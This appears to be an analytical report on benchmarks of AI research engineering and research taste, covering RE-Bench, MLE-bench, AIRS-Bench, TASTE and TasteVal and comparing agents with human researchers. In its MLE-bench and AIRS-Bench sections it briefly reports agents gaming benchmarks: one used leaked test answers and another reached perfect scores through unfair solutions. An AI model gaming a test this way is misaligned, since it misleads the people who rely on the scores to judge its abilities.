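Even with one population and a true bell curve, equal gains in SDs do not necessarily bring equal gains in useful output. Research output seems to vary greatly. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Suppose output rises tenfold between 2 SDs below the median and 2 SDs above it, by the same percentage for each SD. Each SD then multiplies output by about 1.8. If the median researcher produces 1 unit, the first SD above the median adds 0.8 units,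 the second adds 1.4, and the third adds 2.5.

Other work has a ceiling. Both people scored 0.99 out of 1 on the invoice-checking task, so even a far better system could raise the score by only 0.01.

Greenblatt expects AI research to be closer to the first case, at least within the human range, because the best researcher at an AI company is much better than the median one at getting results from a given amount of compute. He also suggests replacing the standard SD with the distance between a company's median researcher and its best few. Forecasters could measure how long AI took to cover that distance. If it took two years, five more years at the same pace would add 2.5 such distances. This method doesn't require a bell curve, but it only works after AI has crossed that range, and it assumes that the measure of research output keeps rising smoothly beyond the best human.

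That last assumption is hard to test in advance. The best person in a profession of 2 million is about 5 SDs above the median, and the SD model adds more than 6 SDs beyond that. Output may rise steeply up to the best human and level off soon after, and we could not detect this from data on people.

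## Tests of research engineering and what they leave out

Forecasters who want to know how good AI is at AI research usually cite RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench. These benchmarks test agents, which are language models with software that lets them write code, run it and act on the results. Each benchmark compares the agents with a different group of people, and all three measure research engineering far better than research taste.

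### Hired experts and doctoral researchers

RE-Bench (2024), from METR, has seven machine-learning tasks, such as fine-tuning a small language model. Participants have eight hours to raise a score as far as they can. METR gave the tasks to 61 experts, who made 71 attempts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. METR reached 32 hours by combining separate attempts and counting the best one, so that result doesn't show how well a single expert would do with more time.

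These attempts show how machine-learning experts' scores are distributed, but there are only about ten attempts per task. METR's time horizons don't use the spread of these scores. Kwa and colleagues explain that an agent passes a RE-Bench task if it reaches the average score of the human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. An agent that barely passes therefore gets the same credit as one that beats every expert.

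OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference by writing the code from scratch. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*, OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to draw up more than 8,300 points to grade. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. The human score is the best of three attempts, so it can't show how much doctoral researchers differ in ability.

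### What a Kaggle medal is worth

*MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model for a given set of data. An agent usually gets 24 hours per contest, and it earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human teams. In October 2024 the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 17% of the contests. By February 2026 the top agent won medals in 78%, but it used leaked test answers. The best agents not known to have used leaked answers won medals in 61%.

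That August, *ScienceFlow* (2026) reported medals in 54 of the 75 contests, or 72%. It counted a contest if any run won a medal, but the public leaderboard averages over runs, so the 72% is not directly comparable with the 61%.

MLE-bench has by far the largest human distribution of the three benchmarks. *Diversity over Scale* (2026) lists the number of teams in 13 of the contests, and they range from 50 to 4,539. But a medal is a poor summary of an agent's place among those teams, because Kaggle's thresholds depend on how many of them entered. *When Agents Train Algorithms* gives the rule for winning any medal, and *MLE-World* (2026) gives the rule for gold. On a bell curve, they work out like this:

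| Teams in the contest | Last rank with a medal | SDs above the mean | Last rank with gold | SDs above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20th | 0.25 | 5th | 1.3 |
| 300 | 100th | 0.43 | 10th | 1.8 |
| 4,539 | 453rd | 1.28 | 19th | 2.6 |

An agent can win a medal in a small contest by beating 60% of the field, but in a large one it has to beat 90%. *MLE-World* uses percentiles instead, and its results support that choice. One agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% of runs against 5.9%), but its average percentile was 10 points lower. In addition, 17 of the study's 31 golds came from a single contest.

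Even the percentiles are approximate. Kaggle does not release its test data, so OpenAI held back part of each contest's public training data and scored the agents on that. The agents were therefore scored on slightly different tests from the human teams. This matters most where scores are close together. In the contest with 4,539 teams, the top score is barely above the median, so a tiny change in accuracy could move an agent past thousands of teams.

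The reference population is also unusual because it consists of teams that chose to enter a particular contest. Some of the contests are old. The 81 teams that tried to identify birds from recordings in 2013 did not have the pretrained models that an agent can use now, so an agent's high rank against them partly reflects a decade of better tools.

### Newer tests use the published record

Several benchmarks from 2026 replace the human participants with the best result in the scientific literature. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, built 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers. An agent has 24 hours and one GPU, and it starts without any code. Its score depends on how far it gets from the worst agent's result toward the published record:

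normalized score = (φ(s) − φ(worst)) / (φ(record) − φ(worst)), where φ(s) = −log₁₀|s − best possible|

Suppose the worst agent gets 0% of the answers right and the record is 90%. Then φ is 0 for the worst agent and 1 for the record. An agent that gets 99% right has a φ and a normalized score of 2, because it makes a tenth as many errors as the record holder.

Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents, built on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. On four of the 20 tasks, at least one agent beat the record. No agent matched it on the other 16.

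Much of the difference between the agents came from whether their code worked. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.08 with a single try and 0.40 when it could test and revise many versions of its program. Invalid submissions count as zero, and its share of valid submissions rose from 17% to 84%. Dividing each average by that share gives the average score of a valid submission, which was about 0.47 with a single try and 0.48 with many. The repeated attempts therefore seem to have helped mainly by producing a program that ran, which is a gain in engineering rather than in ideas. This calculation is rough because the tasks on which a single try succeeds may be easier.

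A later agent did better. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that it scored 0.281 on a code-generation task where the record was 0.187, and beat the record in all three runs. It also got a perfect score on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A perfect score makes the normalized score infinite, and *AIRA_2* attributes most such cases to unfair solutions.

A record is one human result, and usually an exceptional one. An agent that falls short of it might still be better than most researchers, but we can't tell from AIRS-Bench. The conditions also differ, since the researchers who set the records were not limited to a day and one GPU.

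DeepRSI (October 2026) uses long tasks drawn from real machine-learning research. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) groups it with RE-Bench and AIRS-Bench because all three give the agent a task with a fixed metric.

The same is true of RSI Bench, which Yi and Gosai (2026) announced on 2 December in *Introducing RSI Bench*. About 60 researchers contributed its 45 tasks, which range from choosing training data to making models run faster. An agent starts with a working solution and tries to close the gap between that solution's score and a perfect score. If the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, it has closed (74 − 11) / (100 − 11), or 71%, of the gap.

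The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and no model closed more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. There are no human results to compare these figures with, and a perfect score may be impossible on some tasks, so 29.7% could be above or below what a good researcher would manage in the same time.

### What the agent doesn't have to decide

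One AIRS-Bench task uses SVAMP, a collection of short math word problems. The instructions specify the problem and the data to use, and include the program that will calculate the score, which is the share of correct answers. The run lasts at most 24 hours, so the agent never has to decide whether to spend another month on the project.

The agent still has to pick a model, decide how to train it, find its own bugs and judge which version is best. Lupidi and colleagues count these choices as generating hypotheses. They classify AIRS-Bench, RE-Bench and MLE-bench as covering the whole scientific method, and PaperBench as covering everything except the hypothesis stage. By that definition, tests of research skill existed well before 2025. But the hypothesis is always that some method will raise a given score, and the agent can check it within hours.

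The researchers who set the SVAMP record of 94.2% also had to choose a research question, work out which tests would answer it, and decide when they had enough evidence to publish. Their paper's title names a different set of math problems and claims that language models solve word problems better when they understand them deeply. AIRS-Bench includes only their SVAMP score.

Forecasters in 2025 had several benchmarks for AI research but no measure of research taste, because the benchmarks left out those decisions. That April, *MLRC-Bench* (2025) similarly criticized existing tests for not showing whether agents could come up with ideas that were both novel and effective. It used unsolved problems from machine-learning conference competitions, but competition organizers also set the problem and the metric. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop still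 disagreed about how far AI could automate AI research.

Agents do worse when testers leave more of the decisions to them. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and his colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that the agent ran hundreds of experiments and handled the engineering well, but it settled on hypotheses too early, did not backtrack when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing unused. The researchers who wrote the papers scored its work 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and some researchers thought tighter controls would have fixed part of the problem.

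Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) presents 25 challenges in which agents also develop their own experiments and metrics. It reports that all five models tested fell below the benchmark's target.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

To see how much of the job the benchmarks cover, we need a list of its tasks. Economists use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, but its entries are too broad. For example, one task of a computer research scientist is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

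Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list for AI companies, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction.

The tasks that Epoch AI mentions in its proposal can be compared with the benchmarks:

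| Part of the job | Coverage by RE-Bench, MLE-bench, PaperBench, AIRS-Bench and RSI Bench |
|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | All five |
| Deciding which experiment to run next | Partial: the problem is already fixed |
| Watching a training run and fixing problems as they emerge | Partial: runs last hours, on little hardware |
| Summarizing the main findings in a memo | Little: scores depend on the results |
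| Deciding whether to scale up a training recipe | None |
| Keeping large computer clusters working | None |
| Keeping a model reliable once the public is using it | None |
| Coordinating several projects with no clear criterion of success | None |

The benchmarks work best for tasks that one agent can finish in a few hours and that produce a numerical score. They miss some kinds of research taste and a lot of operational work that has little to do with taste, so a rising score shows progress on only part of the job.

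Epoch AI hopes that forecasters could one day extrapolate the share of tasks that AI has automated. It acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that the list describes how people do research now. Future AI systems might skip some of the tasks (they may not need memos, for instance) or make progress in a completely different way. The ratings describe how much AI contributes, not how it compares with people who do the same work, so they can't show how research skill is distributed among humans.

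### Why research skill is hard to test

**Research directions can take months to show results.** Money can't do much to shorten the wait, and the model may be out of date when it ends. Yi and Gosai compared two OpenAI models released about a month apart, and the newer one scored 29.7% against the older one's 24.9%. The delay is a fundamental problem for anyone who wants to measure the latest model. Testers can avoid it by using old research decisions whose results are already known, but the model may have read about them.

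**Published results leak into training data.** Epoch AI ran into this with InnovationEval, which asks agents to come up with a training method as good as one in a recent paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best model that had not been trained on the paper achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished writing up the results, and they had probably been trained on the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, then got the highest score, which Owen and Bye attribute mostly to memory. Testers can solve this with fresh or unpublished papers, as Kapoor's group did, if they have the resources to do so again for every generation of models.

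**The best unpublished results belong to companies.** AI companies have records of experiments that failed, projects they dropped and the reasons they gave at the time. These would make excellent test questions, because no outside model has been trained on them. A company could release old records or run the test itself, but companies have commercial reasons to keep the records secret, and outsiders would find it hard to check a result that a company published about its own model.

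Researchers often run an experiment because they don't know how it will turn out, so one disappointing result is weak evidence of poor judgment. In Kanke's study, AI agents proposed small experiments and said in advance what result would count as a success. AI reviewers judged half of the sound experiments that missed their target to be informative anyway, and found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that hit it.

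No single trial can get around this, which makes it partly a problem of principle, but an average over many trials can. Suppose 30% of a good researcher's projects succeed and 20% of an average researcher's do. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of projects needed from each is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

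**Trials use a lot of computing power.** RSI Bench limits each attempt to 12 H100-hours, where one H100-hour is an hour on one of Nvidia's H100 chips. InnovationEval gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours. OpenRSI, a project that plans tests closer to the scale of real model development, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. At 5,815 H100-hours each, 290 projects would take about 1.7 million H100-hours, and each person in a human comparison group would need the same amount again. Small experiments would cost much less, but somebody would first have to show that people who choose well among small experiments also choose well among large ones.

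**There are few qualified judges, and they disagree.** When no metric captures the value of a piece of research, somebody has to judge it. Kapoor's group asked the original authors to judge because they knew the questions better than ordinary reviewers, but a paper has only a few authors, and they may prefer their own approach. More experts could be recruited with more money.

Disagreement between experts is harder to remove. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI models each spent six days improving the same base model. The improved models' benchmark gains had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings of them. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, they would put a random pair of models in the same order about three times in four. Some of the mismatch is presumably noise, which more raters would reduce. But if experts value different things in research, a model's percentile will depend on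 which experts judge it, however many take part.

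## Tests of judging and predicting research

Much of the cost of testing research skill comes from running experiments, which testers can avoid by asking a model only to judge or rank research ideas, or to write new ones. To decide which answers are right, they have used the results of past experiments, expert opinion, and papers published later. AI systems do well by some of these standards and badly by others.

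### Which of two ideas worked better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training. The forecaster reads a description of both methods and a list of benchmarks, then predicts which method did better on most of them. Both results in a pair come from the same paper, because different papers may test methods under different conditions. The test has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended.

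GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, which Wen and colleagues consider no better than guessing. After they fine-tuned it on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers, it got 77%. The fine-tuned model only had to name the winner, whereas versions trained to write out their reasoning first got about 48%.

GPT-4.1's score of 52% may understate its ability. Each model answers every question twice, with the order of the ideas switched, and a pair counts as wrong if the two answers differ. Random guessing would therefore score only about 25%. If GPT-4.1's answers differed on a fifth of the pairs, for example, it was right on 65% of the rest.

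Researchers rarely publish a new method that does worse than the old ones, so a system could score well by always picking the newer idea. The fine-tuned system doesn't seem to do this, because its accuracy was about the same whether the newer idea had won or lost. It was slightly biased toward longer descriptions, but adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not lead it to pick that idea. It was also 63.6% accurate on unpublished projects from a set of 35, whose results were not available to it.

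For a human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text, judged 45 of the pairs. Five of them judged each pair, each taking about nine minutes. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). These pairs seem harder than the rest, so the experts' 48.9% can't be fairly compared with the system's 77% on the full test.

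The system got only seven more pairs right than the experts did. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven.

The experts' votes also show little sign of shared knowledge. Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between reviewers at a leading conference. But if all five had voted by tossing coins, each would still have agreed with the majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

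Counting only the best of the five experts on each topic raises human accuracy to 60%, which Wen and colleagues call a ceiling. But each topic has about nine pairs, and if five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would average about 69%. The 60% is therefore no evidence that even the best experts could do the task.

The study can't show how this skill varies among researchers either. The participants had published between 2 and 90 papers each, so differences in skill are likely, but a score on nine pairs has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. With 100 pairs per person, the standard error would fall to 5 points. At nine minutes a pair, a panel of 300 people would need about 4,550 hours, which would cost about $650,000 at the rate Kwa and colleagues use for METR's experts. Testing the same number of people on METR's long tasks would cost at least 16 times as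 much.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a similar test from public leaderboards, which list the methods researchers have tried on a benchmark and their scores. They made 11,488 pairs of methods from 724 leaderboards and used about 10,600 of them for training. After training, a small model with 8 billion parameters picked the better method in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. A version that explains its choices got 71%.

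Before training, the small model scored only 20% or 30% (the paper gives both figures). A score that far below 50% on a choice between two options probably means many answers were unusable or changed with the order of the ideas. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer consistently.

The leaderboard pairs compare results from different papers, a weakness that Wen and colleagues avoided. A method may rank higher because its inventors used a larger model, and a trained forecaster could learn to recognize this without judging the idea. The main test set also covers the same years as the training set, so it doesn't test whether the model can predict later research. Mule and colleagues made a separate set to test this, with 705 pairs from outside NLP and results from 2024 or later, and report that the training carried over to it. They compare their model with GPT-5 rather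 than with researchers, so we can't place its 77.1% within the human range.

### Agreement with expert researchers

Benchmark scores can't settle every research decision. For instance, an AI safety project may aim to reduce risks from systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead uses the preferences of experienced researchers as the right answer. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. In the test, an AI model reads two proposals and predicts which one a researcher scored higher.

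At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had given scores at least two points apart. They also allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate human performance, they compared that researcher's preference with the scores of the two people who had discussed the same proposals separately:

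| Judgments included | Agreement with other researchers | Comparisons, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
| The same, with scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 18 |
| The final benchmark | 77% | 85 |

The first four rows compare proposals written for the same question, while most pairs in the final benchmark are written for different questions. Discussion on its own did not increase agreement. Agreement rose only where a researcher was strongly confident, and it fell on the other judgments.

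A simple model shows how much the filtering matters. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability g. Two researchers then agree with probability

g² + (1 − g)²

The 53% agreement rate on ordinary pairs corresponds to g = 0.62, meaning that a researcher would pick the better proposal 62% of the time. The 77% rate on the filtered pairs corresponds to g = 0.87. Because the filtered pairs are clear cases, the 77% doesn't measure how well researchers judge proposals in general. The same model implies that about 13% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, so even a perfect judge would score only about 87%.

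Filtering also favors people over AI models, because it kept only pairs that a person found clear. If Baig and colleagues had selected pairs on which several AI models were confident, the human figure would probably have been lower. They had a good reason for their choice, since a benchmark whose labels are close to random can't measure anything. But the gap between people and models may be larger on these pairs than on research proposals in general.

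The 77% is also rather uncertain, because it could have been from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs Baig and colleagues removed to stop some proposals from appearing too often. A stricter calculation, which uses only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83% on 50 pairs. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts that person's taste.

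Nineteen AI models scored between 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top. The margin of error on a score of 60% is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.10

so the 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%. The true margin is probably wider, because the pairs share proposals and aren't independent. Halving the margin would take about 370 independent pairs.

Together, the results look very much like guessing. If all nineteen models had guessed independently, their scores would average 50% with an SD of 5.2 points, and the best would typically reach about 60%. The actual scores average 52%, with an SD of 5.1 points.

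Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, but only 31% on the 18 pairs written for the same question. Baig and colleagues think that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, although the instructions discourage this. When the researchers hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on those 18 pairs.

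Newer models were not reliably better in Baig and colleagues' test. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, and Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%, but with 92 pairs, only a score of about 39% or lower is clearly worse than guessing.

Fable 5 scored 17 points below the human figure, a gap too large for sampling error to explain easily. But four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those pairs, the gap shrinks to 8 points (62% for Fable 5 and about 70% for people), which could easily be chance with only 52 pairs left. The human figure also comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone.

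TASTE provides one human figure, with no distribution. However, its instructions give a rough human scale by defining scores according to who might have had the idea. A 1 is a typical idea from a language model, a 3 is at the level of a research trainee, and a 5 is at the level of an experienced full-time researcher. The 1,071 ratings of AI-written proposals average 2.5, and 51% of them are at trainee level or above. Nobody rated proposals by actual trainees in the same way, so we don't know whether their work would average 3. The AI-written proposals were also the best of a much larger number that Opus 4.6 had generated.

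*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark that tests how well 12 AI models judge whether a proposal's methods are sound. It uses 1,099 real research proposals with labels taken from reviewers' comments, and experts judged 327 of them without seeing the finished papers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound. A model that approves too many ideas can still rank them well, so this result doesn't show how well it would compare pairs of ideas.

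### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Expert opinion is a good standard for judging research ideas only if it predicts which ideas will work. Two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues suggest that it may not. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), the team recruited more than 100 NLP researchers to write ideas and to review ideas from people and a language model without knowing the source. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel on average.

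In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out both AI and human ideas, and reviewers then judged the finished projects. The AI ideas lost the advantage they had on paper. Reviewers had apparently overrated them at that stage, perhaps because an idea can sound original but have a flaw that appears only when somebody tries to implement it.

Both studies compare the average AI idea with the average human idea. The human ideas came from many researchers, but one or a few ideas per person would reveal little about how much researchers differ in skill. The results also describe language models from 2024, which are far behind current ones.

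Si's results fit the 48.9% that NLP experts scored when predicting the results of experiments. If experts in a field can't tell from a description which idea will work, a model that perfectly imitates their preferences won't be able to either. This may be less true of AI safety proposals, where researchers also judge whether a question is worth answering.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

Another approach measures a paper's value by how quickly other researchers cite it. *TastyBench* (2025), by Parv Mahajan and two co-authors, ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by citation velocity, the rate at which each gained citations in its first 15 months. AI models read a summary of each paper's approach, without its results, and repeatedly choose the better of two projects. The benchmark converts each model's choices into an Elo ranking, and the model's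 score is the correlation between that ranking and the citation ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly, even when the prompt asked them directly to predict citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when given each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. That is enough to put about two-thirds of random pairs of papers in the right order. With only 38 papers, a correlation below about 0.32 can't be distinguished from zero.

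*TastyBench* has no human baseline, so its results can't show that the models lack superhuman research taste, as it concludes. It treats 0.525 as a rough minimum for superhuman ability, but if the best researchers could only reach 0.1 from the same summaries, a model at 0.2 would be superhuman. Mahajan and his co-authors acknowledge the missing baseline and say it is unclear whether people are any good at the task.

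They also consider citations a flawed measure, since a paper may gain them because its authors are famous or had a lot of computing power. The sample includes only published papers with at least 20 citations, so it can't show whether a model would recognize a project that will fail. Leaving out the least-cited papers also makes ranking harder, because the remaining papers are more alike.

*IdeaTaste*, from November 2026, tests whether AI models choose the same research as people. AI agents search a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and write proposals for new work. Zhong and colleagues compare the proposals with the papers researchers in that field published between January and August 2026. They used six language models and four fields, including code generation and machine learning systems, and collected more than 90,000 proposals.

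One measure divides the number of sources that two documents both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If a proposal and a paper each cite 30 sources and share 10, the result is 10/50, or 20%. Each proposal gets the figure for its closest match among the papers, and vice versa.

The other measure splits an idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A language model decides which parts of a human paper match some AI proposal. Rare matches count for more, and if a share p of human papers match another human paper on some part, that part has a weight of

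w = −log₂(p)

If 80% match on the type of contribution and 5% on the research plan, a matching plan counts about 13 times as much as a matching type.

Zhong and colleagues set the human level by comparing each 2026 paper with the other 2026 papers. In the field of machine learning systems, human papers scored 13.6% for ideas. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 4.3% when it chose its own topics, about a third of the human level. Averaged over all models, fields and set-ups, AI proposals reached 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. They matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans.

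This human level is that of a whole community, so it doesn't show how individual researchers differ. It also favors people, because the researchers who wrote the 2026 papers could read one another's work and react to new AI models as they came out, while the agents had only the literature up to 2025. Separating taste from information would require asking researchers to write proposals from that same literature, ideally in a field they had not followed since then.

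A proposal that matches nothing might also be an original idea that the community missed. Zhong and colleagues checked this by having experts compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated proposals with no human counterpart lowest. They thought AI proposals were closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in chances of success. These ratings are some evidence against the objection, though they rely on experts to predict success from a description.

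The score also may not track progress in research ability, since an older, weaker model can do much better than a newer one. In machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, scored 4.3% at matching human ideas, about three times the 1.4% scored by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026.

### Why the results conflict

The most successful forecasters had trained on thousands of examples of the same task. Their results show that published papers contain enough information to predict some outcomes, but an ordinary model may not use that information when it plans research. TASTE is too small to provide much training data, but Baig and colleagues tried adding example judgments to the prompt, along with the instructions the researchers had received. The examples raised Moonshot's Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% and lowered Claude Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. Baig and colleagues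 concluded from the models' explanations that the models often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher likes.

The tests also reward different choices. Suppose one project will almost certainly improve a benchmark score by a little, while another will probably fail but would change the field if it worked. A test based on measured outcomes would treat the first project as the right answer. A test based on citations would favor the second if it succeeded, but would leave it out if it failed and nobody published the result. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste, which is picking a good problem, from tactical taste, which is finding a good way to work on it. Predicting which of two methods will score higher mostly takes tactical taste, so a model could do it well and still pick poor problems.

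This also explains how experts can score 49% at predicting experimental results and 77% in TASTE, where the right answer is another researcher's opinion. Experts who all share a mistaken belief would do badly at predicting results but very well in TASTE, because they would agree with each other.

Experiments can't settle every disagreement between researchers. In the recorded discussions for TASTE, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize, and experiments could settle many of these. Another 21% arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of making progress differently, and a model's judgments can't match both sides of such a dispute.

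The results for AI-written ideas conflict partly because Si's reviewers rated ideas one at a time, while *IdeaTaste* judges thousands together. If a model writes the same clever proposal a hundred times, each copy may get a high rating, but together they cover very little of a field. AI proposals do repeat one another. In the field of machine learning systems, Zhong and colleagues measured idea diversity at 85% for human papers and 17% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when it was given no topic.

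Forecasters would need the spread of individual scores to convert any of these results into standard deviations of research taste, but the published human figures are a majority vote, a rate of agreement and group averages. Even a full distribution of scores would cover only part of the skill, because researchers seldom have to choose a project from a written description alone. They can often run a small experiment first and change their plans based on the result.

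## Tests of choosing and learning from experiments

To see how well a model learns from results, testers have to run the experiments it asks for. Two benchmarks from October 2026 do this. In TasteVal, AI models and human experts try to raise a score on the same assigned problems. In rTaste, models choose their own questions and no people take part.

### One model plans and another writes the code

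In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure what they call experimental taste, which is all of research taste except the choice of problem. Daniel Kokotajlo and two other forecasters from the AI Futures Project helped design the benchmark.

TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep private so that future models can't train on them. They published one example, in which the researcher (a person or an AI model) chooses training data for a small language model. The researcher picks 500 million tokens, or word fragments, from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a model on the selection. The score is that model's average prediction error on clean text, with every language counting equally.

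The languages have very unequal amounts of text, with 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. An equal share for each language would be about 55 million tokens, so the Zulu text would have to appear nearly five times. It might be better to repeat it less and give the space to another language, but finding out requires experiments.

The researcher can't write code. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 carries it out and reports the results without offering advice. A monitor rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the coding agent. Human experts use the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the comparison.

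Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, or after 120 hours in total. The researcher sees a validation score after each experiment that produces a model, but the final score comes from a hidden test set. This makes it harder to benefit from a lucky validation result.

### The compute multiplier

A researcher with good taste wastes fewer experiments and so reaches a given result with less computing. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measure taste by comparing how many GPU-hours the experts and the model needed to reach the highest score that both achieved:

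compute multiplier = experts' GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

Suppose a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert's final result scores 1. The expert reaches 0.5 after 4 GPU-hours, 0.8 after 12 and 1.0 after 36. Three imaginary models would then get these results:

| Model's progress | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 0.5 at hour 40 | 4 / 40 = 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reaches 0.8 at hour 40 | 12 / 40 = 0.3 | 0.8 |
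| Reaches 1.0 at hour 18 and ends at 1.1 | 36 / 18 = 2 | 1.1 |

Only serial computing counts, because the researcher runs one experiment at a time.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. These are some of the results:

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
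| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 matched the experts' score with less than half their computing, and it is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks, and eight tasks are too few to average this out.

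The 2.30 is also partly an indirect estimate. Comparing a model with the experts gives little information if the model is far above or below them, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with a reference closer to its own level and then link the references together. For the newest models that reference is Claude Opus 5, so the figure for Opus 5.5 combines its lead over Opus 5 with an estimate of how Opus 5 compares with the experts.

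Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper, at an average of $282 per run compared with $9,123 for an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn value an expert's time at $119 an hour, and the median expert worked 67 hours, so salary accounts for most of the difference. The 40 hours of H100 time cost only about $100 in either case. In a large training experiment, computing can cost far more than the researcher's time, so the compute multiplier would matter more relative to the saving in salary.

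A model's multiplier also depends on how much reasoning it does between experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at the maximum. Separating the researcher from the coding agent seems to matter much less. Opus 4.8 scored 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 in the usual arrangement.

### Why the two trends differ

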